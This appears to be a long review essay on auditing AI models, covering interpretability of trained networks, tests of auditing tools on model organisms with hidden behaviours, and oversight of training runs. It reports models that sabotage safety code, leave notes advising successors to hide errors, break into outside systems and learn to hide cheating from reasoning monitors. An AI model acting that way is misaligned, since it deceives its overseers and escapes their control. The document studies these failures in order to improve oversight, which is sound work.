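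This is one of the clearest cases of theory deriving a network's features instead of assuming them. It gives some support to the idea that a theory of training could justify how researchers divide a network into parts. However, the theorem describes only the best weights for an objective, not the path gradient descent takes to them. The team showed by experiment that small networks of this kind do approach the predicted weights. To use the theorem, an analyst would need to know the task, the architecture and the penalty, but would not need the training checkpoints.

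Researchers can also disagree about a network's algorithm even when they have a correct theory of its weights. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. The result matches patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had found in the weights of finished networks, but researchers later disputed how such networks compute the answer.

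### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The theorem predicts 56 frequencies for modulus 113, while the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to the architecture in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed representation of the inputs learned every frequency. Networks that learned their own representation, or had a second hidden layer, used far fewer.

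They also proved that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. Suppose a network adds up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies will do. For a modulus ten times larger, six will do. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

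McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a different group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group.

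Whether this makes the clock and the pizza the same depends on the purpose of the explanation. A theorist who wants to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn can use the abstract explanation. An auditor who wants to know which sums the network answers with the lowest confidence needs the more detailed one, because only the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

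Modular multiplication shows how a finished network can look harder to understand than it is. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on it used all the frequencies, and researchers took this to mean a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these analyses measured frequencies with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper orders the numbers by exponent, it finds that the network uses only a few frequencies. This correction came from the mathematics of the task and needed no record of training.

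These successes all come from tasks that people already understood completely. Simon and colleagues, who want a general theory of deep learning, expect that a theory suited to realistic networks will break down in many small, handcrafted cases. Conversely, what worked for modular addition may not work for language models, where nobody can write down the right algorithm in advance.

### Induction heads and degeneracy

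With induction heads, too, the study of finished models came first. Nanda told AXRP that the circuit, found in small transformers, had since appeared in every transformer he and his colleagues had looked at, up to about 13 billion weights. The circuit gave theorists such as Muşat and colleagues a specific structure whose formation they could try to derive. Without it, they would have known that in-context learning improves suddenly, but not what their equations should describe.

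Varma and colleagues suggest why in-context learning can fade during long training. They cite work by Singh and colleagues in which it faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Unlike memorised answers, copying from the context works on new examples, so with enough data it should be the more efficient circuit, and weight decay should preserve it. This is still a hypothesis, but it applies a theory developed for grokking to a circuit that people found by other means.

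The idea of degeneracy has mostly passed from the theory of learning to the study of finished models. Gordon and colleagues, for example, needed only a model's final weights to sort tokens into clusters, but they took the method of sampling nearby weights and the formula for how the model would respond to a change in its data from singular learning theory. They could have found part of the structure without the theory, since half of their clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders.

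Degeneracy and efficiency can also lead to different predictions about which solution training will favour. In the network whose output is abx, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same local learning coefficient, but their squared weights sum to 2 and about 100, so weight decay strongly favours the first. An analyst can calculate both quantities from the finished network, but to tell which influenced the outcome, she would need to know whether the developer used weight decay.

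## How the training method affects what an audit of the finished model finds

Auditors usually test their methods on model organisms. The case for studying finished models also relies on such tests, since Google DeepMind counts finding a model organism's hidden goal among its proxy tasks. A good score is reassuring only if the method would also find the same behaviour in a model that acquired it differently. Researchers can check this by testing whether an audit of models' internals finds a behaviour equally well in models that show it equally often but learned it through different training.

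### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms start as ordinary chat models, which researchers then fine-tune on texts about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark even on how the model processes unrelated text. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of general text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations in the middle layer:

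δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They read δ in two main ways. They used a tool called Patchscope to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, so that the model output words associated with δ. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations. When steered this way, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking wrote about cake in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

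Minder and colleagues gave these results to an automated auditor, which could also send the models up to five prompts. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. An auditor without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always predicting text about cake. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tried, so the trace had been lowering the loss there. On general text, it fell in two of the three.

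Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. When the data had equal amounts of original and unrelated text, the auditor's average grade never rose above the level for naming the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one from the Llama family, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the weakening came from the change in training and how much from the weaker behaviour.

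Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An auditing method that reads δ could do very well on narrowly trained model organisms but still miss a fault that came from ordinary post-training.

### Four versions of each hidden behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a model for each of 14 hidden behaviours, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. Models learned a behaviour either from chats that demonstrated it or from documents that described it. To discourage confessions, the researchers fine-tuned some models only on good answers and trained others with KTO, a method that also penalises bad ones.

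Across the auditing tools, the automated auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents without KTO, but only 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on chats with KTO.

Whether looking inside a model helped also depended on how the model was trained. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. In favourable conditions, a tool can help a lot. In the easiest version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

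Some of the differences come from how well a tool matches the format of the training data. The best tool overall, which has the audited model continue plain text, succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Its gains on models trained on chats were modest, and mostly disappeared with KTO.

These results still don't answer the question exactly, because the researchers didn't make the four versions show each behaviour equally often. The versions also differed in how readily they confessed, and an auditor can use a confession without looking inside the model.

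### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for how often each model showed its behaviour. They used two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, and three harmless behaviours. Some models gave false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F for a cake. Some favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, and others mentioned submarines when discussing military topics.

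They trained each behaviour into each base model in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned an existing chat model on chats, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better one.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, was meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated OLMo's ordinary DPO stage, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, but changed or added under 2.5 per cent of the pairs to favour the behaviour. This imitates a developer whose post-training data happen to encourage unwanted behaviour.

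Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models gives 42 models. The full set of 61 also includes versions trained on data in a different order or from a different source.

The team measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts, and adjusted the training until the rates roughly matched across versions. The rates were about 30 per cent for baking, 12 per cent for Italian food and 77 per cent for submarines. Nearly all versions came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The team excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main comparison, because a reader could often guess the behaviour from those models' ordinary answers.

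They then compared four methods of interpreting the models:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Steering adds the difference in activations between the trained model and an earlier checkpoint, much as Minder and colleagues did.
- The logit lens converts that difference into probabilities for tokens, as if it were the output of the last layer.
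- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

For the first two methods, a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour had to guess it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the behaviour marked the relevant tokens among the 100 most likely, and the score was their average total probability. A high lens score therefore means that the lens output contains evidence of the behaviour, but an auditor might still fail to recognise it.

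Here are the scores for the OLMo submarine models in the main comparison:

| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Chats with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Chats alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest. The strength of the behaviour can't explain this, since the model with the lowest score mentioned submarines most often.

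The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour, the base model or the interpretability method. Integrated DPO was the most consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison, though the logit lens on the Italian food models was an exception. The auditor using the oracles named the right behaviour 10.8 per cent of the time on models trained with integrated DPO, against about 41 per cent across all the trained models.

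### How robust the differences are

Retraining the OLMo baking models with the data in two other orders hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't random noise. But the baking behaviour was hard to find whatever the training method, so the scores were all close to zero and had little room to vary. The team didn't have the resources to repeat the test on a behaviour that was easier to find.

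Adding unrelated data to the training set had no consistent effect when the models showed the behaviour at matching rates. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and changed little in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable drop, probably in part because their models also learned the behaviour less well, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

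When the team retrained the submarine models on newly generated examples, keeping the behaviour and training method the same, the behaviour was generally harder to find with the logit lens and steering.

The 96 additional models came from distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the behaviour. Those that learned from the trained models had an average oracle accuracy of 16.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for the trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their fine-tuning data are written in an unnatural style, which the new models don't pick up. If so, these auditing methods succeed partly by detecting the style of the data. However, models that learned from a model that had only been prompted to show the behaviour were comparatively easy to read, though some of them also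 showed the behaviour where they shouldn't.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did so badly that the team left them out of the main results. Only one of 12 models scored above the noise on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. All five of the submarine models the team tested scored above the noise on military prompts, but an auditor would need to know the topic already to choose such prompts.

The behaviour rates were also matched only to within 6 percentage points, which is a small difference for submarines but a large one for Italian food. Among the OLMo models, one version favoured Italian food in 9.2 per cent of answers and another in 14.5 per cent, over one and a half times as often. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each behaviour at only one rate, and that small differences in ordinary behaviour remained. They also used harmless behaviours in models with about a billion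 weights, and their integrated method changed only one stage of training. They expect behaviours introduced at earlier stages to be harder to find, but haven't tested this.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Two models can show the same behaviour equally often but differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-tested 19 of the OLMo models and found that some had lost general ability during training. In one pair that gave false baking advice equally often, one model answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens revealed more relevant tokens in the model that answered normally. Across the 19 models, logit-lens scores correlated with chat quality (0.61) and with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.76).

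Narrow training may therefore leave a trace that makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find, or damage the model so that the behaviour becomes harder to interpret.

Nineteen models are too few to separate the effect of damage from the effect of the training method that caused it. Wang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from another collection of 80 models, each of which follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained each model on its own rule with DPO. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve as an aid to finding the rule. Changes in measured damage and naturalness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. This is still a correlation, and the logit lens was only one of nine tools they tried.

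If damage explains much of the variation, an auditor may not need a training history to account for it. She can measure the finished model's general ability and compare it with that of similar models. When the model is badly damaged, she should put less weight on a logit-lens search that finds nothing.

### What a benchmark score means for another model

An audit's error rate depends on how the model was trained, so a single benchmark score can't be applied to every model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that her method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds the behaviour with probability s when it is present, then after finding nothing she should lower that chance to

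0.1(1 − s) / (1 − 0.1s)

The chance falls to 5.1 per cent with the 51.3 per cent success rate for the easiest models in AuditBench, but only to 8.0 per cent with the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest. An auditor who used the easiest models' rate for one of the hardest models would be too confident.

Benchmark developers should therefore say how they made their models. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend reporting how often each model shows its behaviour, matching that rate across versions, and testing every auditing method on models made in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise advise testing on varied models, because nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

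These studies didn't test whether auditors need the training history, because none of them gave it to some auditors and withheld it from others. Knowing the training method could help an auditor decide how much to trust a negative result, if someone had measured error rates on similar models, but it wouldn't necessarily help her find more. In AuditBench's hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an auditor who chose the best tool for the training method would have gained very little.

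The comparison with an earlier checkpoint comes closest to testing whether knowing a model's history helps an audit. With that comparison, one submarine model had a logit-lens score of 0.687. Without it, every submarine model in the table scored below 0.001. One checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared can clearly be valuable. But the researchers knew which checkpoint to use, and the logit-lens results often changed a lot when they tried a different reference model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

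### An experiment that would test the value of history

To test whether history helps, researchers would need models made in several ways, with matched behaviour rates and similar general abilities. They should include models with no hidden behaviour, to count false alarms, and save checkpoints from every training run. They would then assign auditors at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the auditors receive |
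|---|---|
| 1 | The final weights and one reference model |
| 2 | The same, plus a description of the training method |
| 3 | The same as group 2, plus the checkpoints |
| 4 | The same as group 3, plus the training data |

Every group should have the same time and computing power, because checkpoints take effort to examine and may distract auditors from better methods. Another group could receive a description of a different model's training. If that group did as well as group 2, the benefit to group 2 would come from having more ideas to try, not from accurate information about the model.

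The fourth group needs special care because a text search of the training data could reveal a planted behaviour, as in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. A fairer test would also include behaviours that arise from the rewards in reinforcement learning.

Researchers should record how often each group finds the behaviour, how often it reports one that isn't there, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent takes about 385 independent runs per group. Automated auditors make that many runs feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 896 times for each set of tools. But repeated runs on the same model aren't independent, so the number of different models matters more than the number of runs.

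If group 1 did as well as the other groups for every training method, that would be good evidence that finished models are enough for this kind of audit. If group 2 did better only on confidence, that would mean that history helps auditors interpret a negative result but doesn't help them find more behaviours. Group 3 would have to find behaviours that group 2 missed, without raising more false alarms, to provide evidence that auditors need checkpoints.

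## Auditing the training run as well as the finished model

An auditor who receives checkpoints and training data, as in that proposed experiment, is carrying out a training audit. This means examining how a developer made a model, as distinct from examining the model itself. It draws on five kinds of record, and each can answer questions that the final weights usually can't:

| Record | A question it can answer |
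|---|---|
| Training data | Did somebody plant the behaviour, or did it come from data that nobody had checked? |
| Reward signals and environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning | Did cheating earn high scores? |
| Checkpoints | When did the behaviour appear, and what else changed at that time? |
| Logs, including transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks | Did the model try to deceive anyone during training, and how often? |
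| Decisions to pause, restart or patch the run | How many earlier versions failed before this one passed? |

To see why the last row matters, suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the runs that produce a certain fault and never raises a false alarm, and the developer discards every run it flags. If 10 per cent of runs produce the fault, a run that passes has a 1 per cent chance of having it. If 90 per cent of runs produce it, the chance is 47 per cent. An auditor who sees only the passing model can't tell which situation applies, but a record of nine discarded runs would point to the second. There are also theoretical cases in which no practicable inspection of a finished model can reveal that its trainer tampered with it.

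Some harm also happens before a model is finished. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators think a check at the end of development misses behaviour that arises during training or when a company uses a model internally. For example, one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot during a training task.

### Catching deception before it is established

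Hubinger, who later led the experiment with the 2024 trigger, set out the main safety argument for studying training in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He distinguishes inspection transparency, which means understanding a trained model by examining it, from training process transparency, which means understanding when and why its features emerge. He treats the two as compatible and, like Nanda, puts inspection first.

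He goes further because a model might be deceptive, by which he means that it looks aligned because it understands the training process and is playing along. Ruling this out is hard because an auditor has to show that something is absent, and because the model could work against her. It might decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and hardly think about deception before then. It could do this without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts.

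To Hubinger, gradient descent seems easier to deal with than a deceptive model, because it moves in small local steps that researchers might learn to follow. He suspects their only real chance of understanding deceptive models is to understand how they are trained. With good enough tools, researchers would see a model planning to evade them before it could. They might also prevent deception by stopping something it depends on from developing.

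This argument gives a reason to think that watching training closely enough would work, but no reason to think that other methods would fail. It also assumes that researchers can recognise deception when it is only beginning to form. In the best-studied case, induction heads, researchers found the early signs only after seeing the finished circuit. Kendiukhov, who also wants to move safety work from auditing after training to governing the training itself, faces the same difficulty.

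### Warning signs during training

For fine-tuning, researchers already have a signal that they can compute before training starts. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted chat models to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations gives a direction v for the trait. To screen a dataset, they compared its answers with the answers the model itself would give to the same prompts:

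ΔP = average of [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

A positive ΔP means that the training answers are more flattering than the model's own, by the model's internal measure, so fine-tuning on them should make the model more flattering.

The team studied flattery, malice and making things up in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's direction, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Directions for other traits also gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so the signal is only partly specific to the trait. To test whether the method could screen data before training, the team selected real chats by their scores and then fine-tuned on them. High-scoring chats strengthened the trait more than random ones did. An auditor can use this method only for traits she has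 thought of.

Narrow fine-tuning can also have broad effects. A model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to morally dubious characters that became more active in misaligned models. They also varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the feature could already be more active, even though their behavioural tests found no misalignment.

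That is a promising early warning, but it was found in retrospect. The team picked the feature by looking at models that were already misaligned, and compared separate fine-tuning runs with different mixtures of data. Nobody has used this method to show that the feature would give warning during a new run, or to measure how often it would rise for harmless reasons.

Auditors have a reason to examine training environments as well as activations because models can learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score by cheating at a task. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described how to cheat at certain coding tasks, then trained it on those tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that misbehaviour on unrelated tests rose sharply just when the model learned to cheat. When asked to work on code for safety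 research, the model tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated just as much, but the misbehaviour mostly didn't spread beyond them. Two runs can therefore have the same rate of cheating but produce very different models because of one line in the prompt. An auditor with access to the training environments could read that line, and she could also find the misbehaviour in the finished model if she tested it as an agent.

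Developers now watch for such signs while models train. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting misalignment flags across the steps of a reinforcement learning run and using the counts to decide whether to continue, change or pause it. The counts are used prospectively, but the post gives no rates of detection or false alarm. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

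### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

An auditor who finds a behaviour may want to know which training examples produced it. Biderman and colleagues warn in their paper on training dynamics that researchers often confuse two versions of this question. One is what would happen if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again, and the other is how each example affected this particular model in the actual run. The answers differ because data seen late in training have more influence. An auditor investigating one model needs the second answer.

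Barez and colleagues list TracIn as an efficient way to estimate it from the training trajectory. A gradient step on example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the loss on one example. The loss on a test question q therefore falls by about η∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(q). Adding this up over the steps that used z gives

influence of z on q ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, q)

Researchers don't save the weights at every step, so they sum over saved checkpoints, using each one to represent the steps around it.

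A model with one weight shows what the checkpoints contribute. Let w start at 0, let the loss on both z and q be ½(w − 1)², and train only on z with a step size of 0.1. The loss on q falls by 0.50, and the estimate summed over all steps is 0.53. At the end of training both gradients are almost zero, so the same calculation on the final weights would suggest that z had no influence. With a checkpoint only every ten steps, the estimate is 1.14 if it includes the starting weights and 0.14 if it doesn't.

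### How often to save a checkpoint

Sparse checkpoints also make it easy to miss a change altogether. If a change lasts for d tokens, the developer saves a checkpoint every s tokens, and the change is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checkpoints, the chance that at least one falls within it is

d / s, or 1 if d is larger than s

If a developer saves a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, a change that lasts 2.5 billion tokens has a 25 per cent chance of containing one. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied formed over about that many tokens early in training, so a schedule whose first save came at 10 billion tokens would always miss their formation. The auditor would still have checkpoints from before and after the change, so she could see that the heads had formed, but not in what order their parts developed.

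Saving checkpoints more often takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. If the model trains on 15 trillion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens produces 1,500 copies, or 3 petabytes, and saving one every 2.5 billion produces 12 petabytes. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, the developer also needs the optimiser's state. With a common optimiser that keeps two running averages, plus a more precise copy of the weights, each checkpoint takes up about 12 terabytes.

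Resuming training from a full checkpoint lets the developer recreate a missing stretch of the run. Training again on 10 billion of 15 trillion tokens takes less than 0.1 per cent of the original computation. A developer could therefore save full checkpoints rarely, record the exact order of the data, and replay a stretch when an auditor asks about it. This works only if the replay follows nearly the same path as the original run.

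Another option is to save checkpoints often, keep only the latest fifty, and store those permanently if a monitor triggers an alert. This requires a signal that can be detected in real time. Plateaus in the local learning coefficient wouldn't work, since researchers can recognise one only after it has ended. Checkpoints should also be more frequent early in training, as they are in Pythia. However many checkpoints there are, an auditor who wants to follow features needs a way to match them across checkpoints, such as a crosscoder.

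Transcripts need much less storage. If a reinforcement learning run produced 100 million transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, storing them at four bytes per token would take 8 terabytes, as much as four copies of the trillion-weight model. A developer can therefore keep everything the model wrote during this stage of training, but reading it all is difficult.

### Checking that the records are genuine

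An outside auditor also has to know that the records describe the model she is auditing. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a scheme for this called proof of training data. The developer hands over a transcript of the training run containing the data in order, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then makes several checks.

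She first confirms that the initial weights came from a random seed the developer had committed to, so that the developer couldn't choose special starting weights. She then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. She also checks whether the model does slightly better on examples it has just seen, a temporary effect that will be missing for any data the developer claims to have used but didn't.

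In the run with 1,500 checkpoints, repeating a random sample of ten stretches would take under 1 per cent of the original computation. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, the sample would include at least one of them 65 per cent of the time, but it would almost certainly miss a single falsified stretch.

In experiments on small language models, the checks caught every attack known from earlier work, but there is no proof that they would catch all attacks. Computer chips don't repeat a long calculation exactly, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a developer might hide something within them. A small amount of undisclosed data could also escape notice, and may be enough to create a backdoor. The verifier also needs the data and the weights, which developers guard closely. Reinforcement learning is even harder to verify, because the model generates much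 of its own training data. A verifier could replay the weight updates from recorded transcripts, but she would have to check separately that the model had written them.

No developer is known to offer anything like this for a frontier model. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents later edits but can't show that the transcripts were complete when they were stored. Even simple figures are hard to check. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure derived from the loss on text, has changed over time, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

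### What developers check during training

OpenAI proposed rules for its own reinforcement learning in September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. The company admits it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

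OpenAI's guidelines cover most of what a training audit would examine. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual and automated review of datasets, graders that penalise models for exploiting their environments, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test before training has to stop. Under the guidelines, developers should also use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandboxes that contain it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, since a fault could pass to a new model that way.

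These rules apply only to reinforcement learning, not pre-training. They cover what a developer should record, but not what anyone else may see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The system cards for GPT-6.2, by contrast, describe tests of behaviour, such as whether agents bypass restrictions or mislead users.

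### Letting outsiders see the training run

Also in September, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic acted first, and in October Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

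OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Two of the agreements include something close to a training audit. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). It will have access to checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and reinforcement learning transcripts that show the model's reasoning and rewards.

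Transcripts and scores saved during training allow a fairly direct check of whether training encouraged the model to undermine safeguards. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores above the average for a task. If attempts in which the model undermined a safeguard scored 0.7 on average, and other attempts at the same tasks scored 0.5, training was encouraging subversion even if it was rare. The final weights don't contain those scores. The check still depends on recognising subversion in the transcripts, and a very rare kind may leave too few examples to compare.

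METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will choose its own priorities within that run. It will have access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training, which is closer to checking an audit of the finished model.

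Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo can look only at agreed models, periods and questions, and can speak only to approved staff. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That is a serious gap for a training audit, because staff are likely to discuss on Slack why they restarted or patched a run. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

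### How far the law reaches

Current law gives regulators some access to information about training, but little of this access amounts to an audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and data, and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also demand access to some models, including their source code, to evaluate them. Neither power clearly extends to every checkpoint and transcript. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit.

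OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, shows how one developer reads them. It applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An intermediate checkpoint that nobody uses would normally fall outside it.

Two less direct routes may provide more access to the training run. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents. A court can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents, which might include training logs, but only after something has gone wrong.

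### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

Monitoring a training run requires substantial but not prohibitive resources. OpenAI's system uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. It adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security also significantly delayed research.

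Reading the records may be the harder problem. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A training audit that relies on such agents needs its own estimate of how often they are wrong, and error rates measured on model organisms may not apply to that audit.

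Secrecy is harder to resolve with money. A person familiar with the companies' dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can also be what an assessor needs to judge a risk. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this. OpenAI may withhold evidence to protect security or intellectual property, but not because the evidence is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence is missing, but they still couldn't check the conclusions themselves.

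Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 of 10 million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,100 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent of them real. If automated investigators then dismiss 99 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones, people have to review about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Too many false alerts would make that rule hard to follow.

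### When training spoils the signal

A model may learn to hide whatever developers train against, including warning signs, and Hubinger wanted tools that would stay accurate even under such training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read a coding agent's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. When they made these flags part of the reward, the agent eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it. This is why the September guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought. The same caution applies to persona vectors and other internal signals, although nobody knows whether they would fail as easily.

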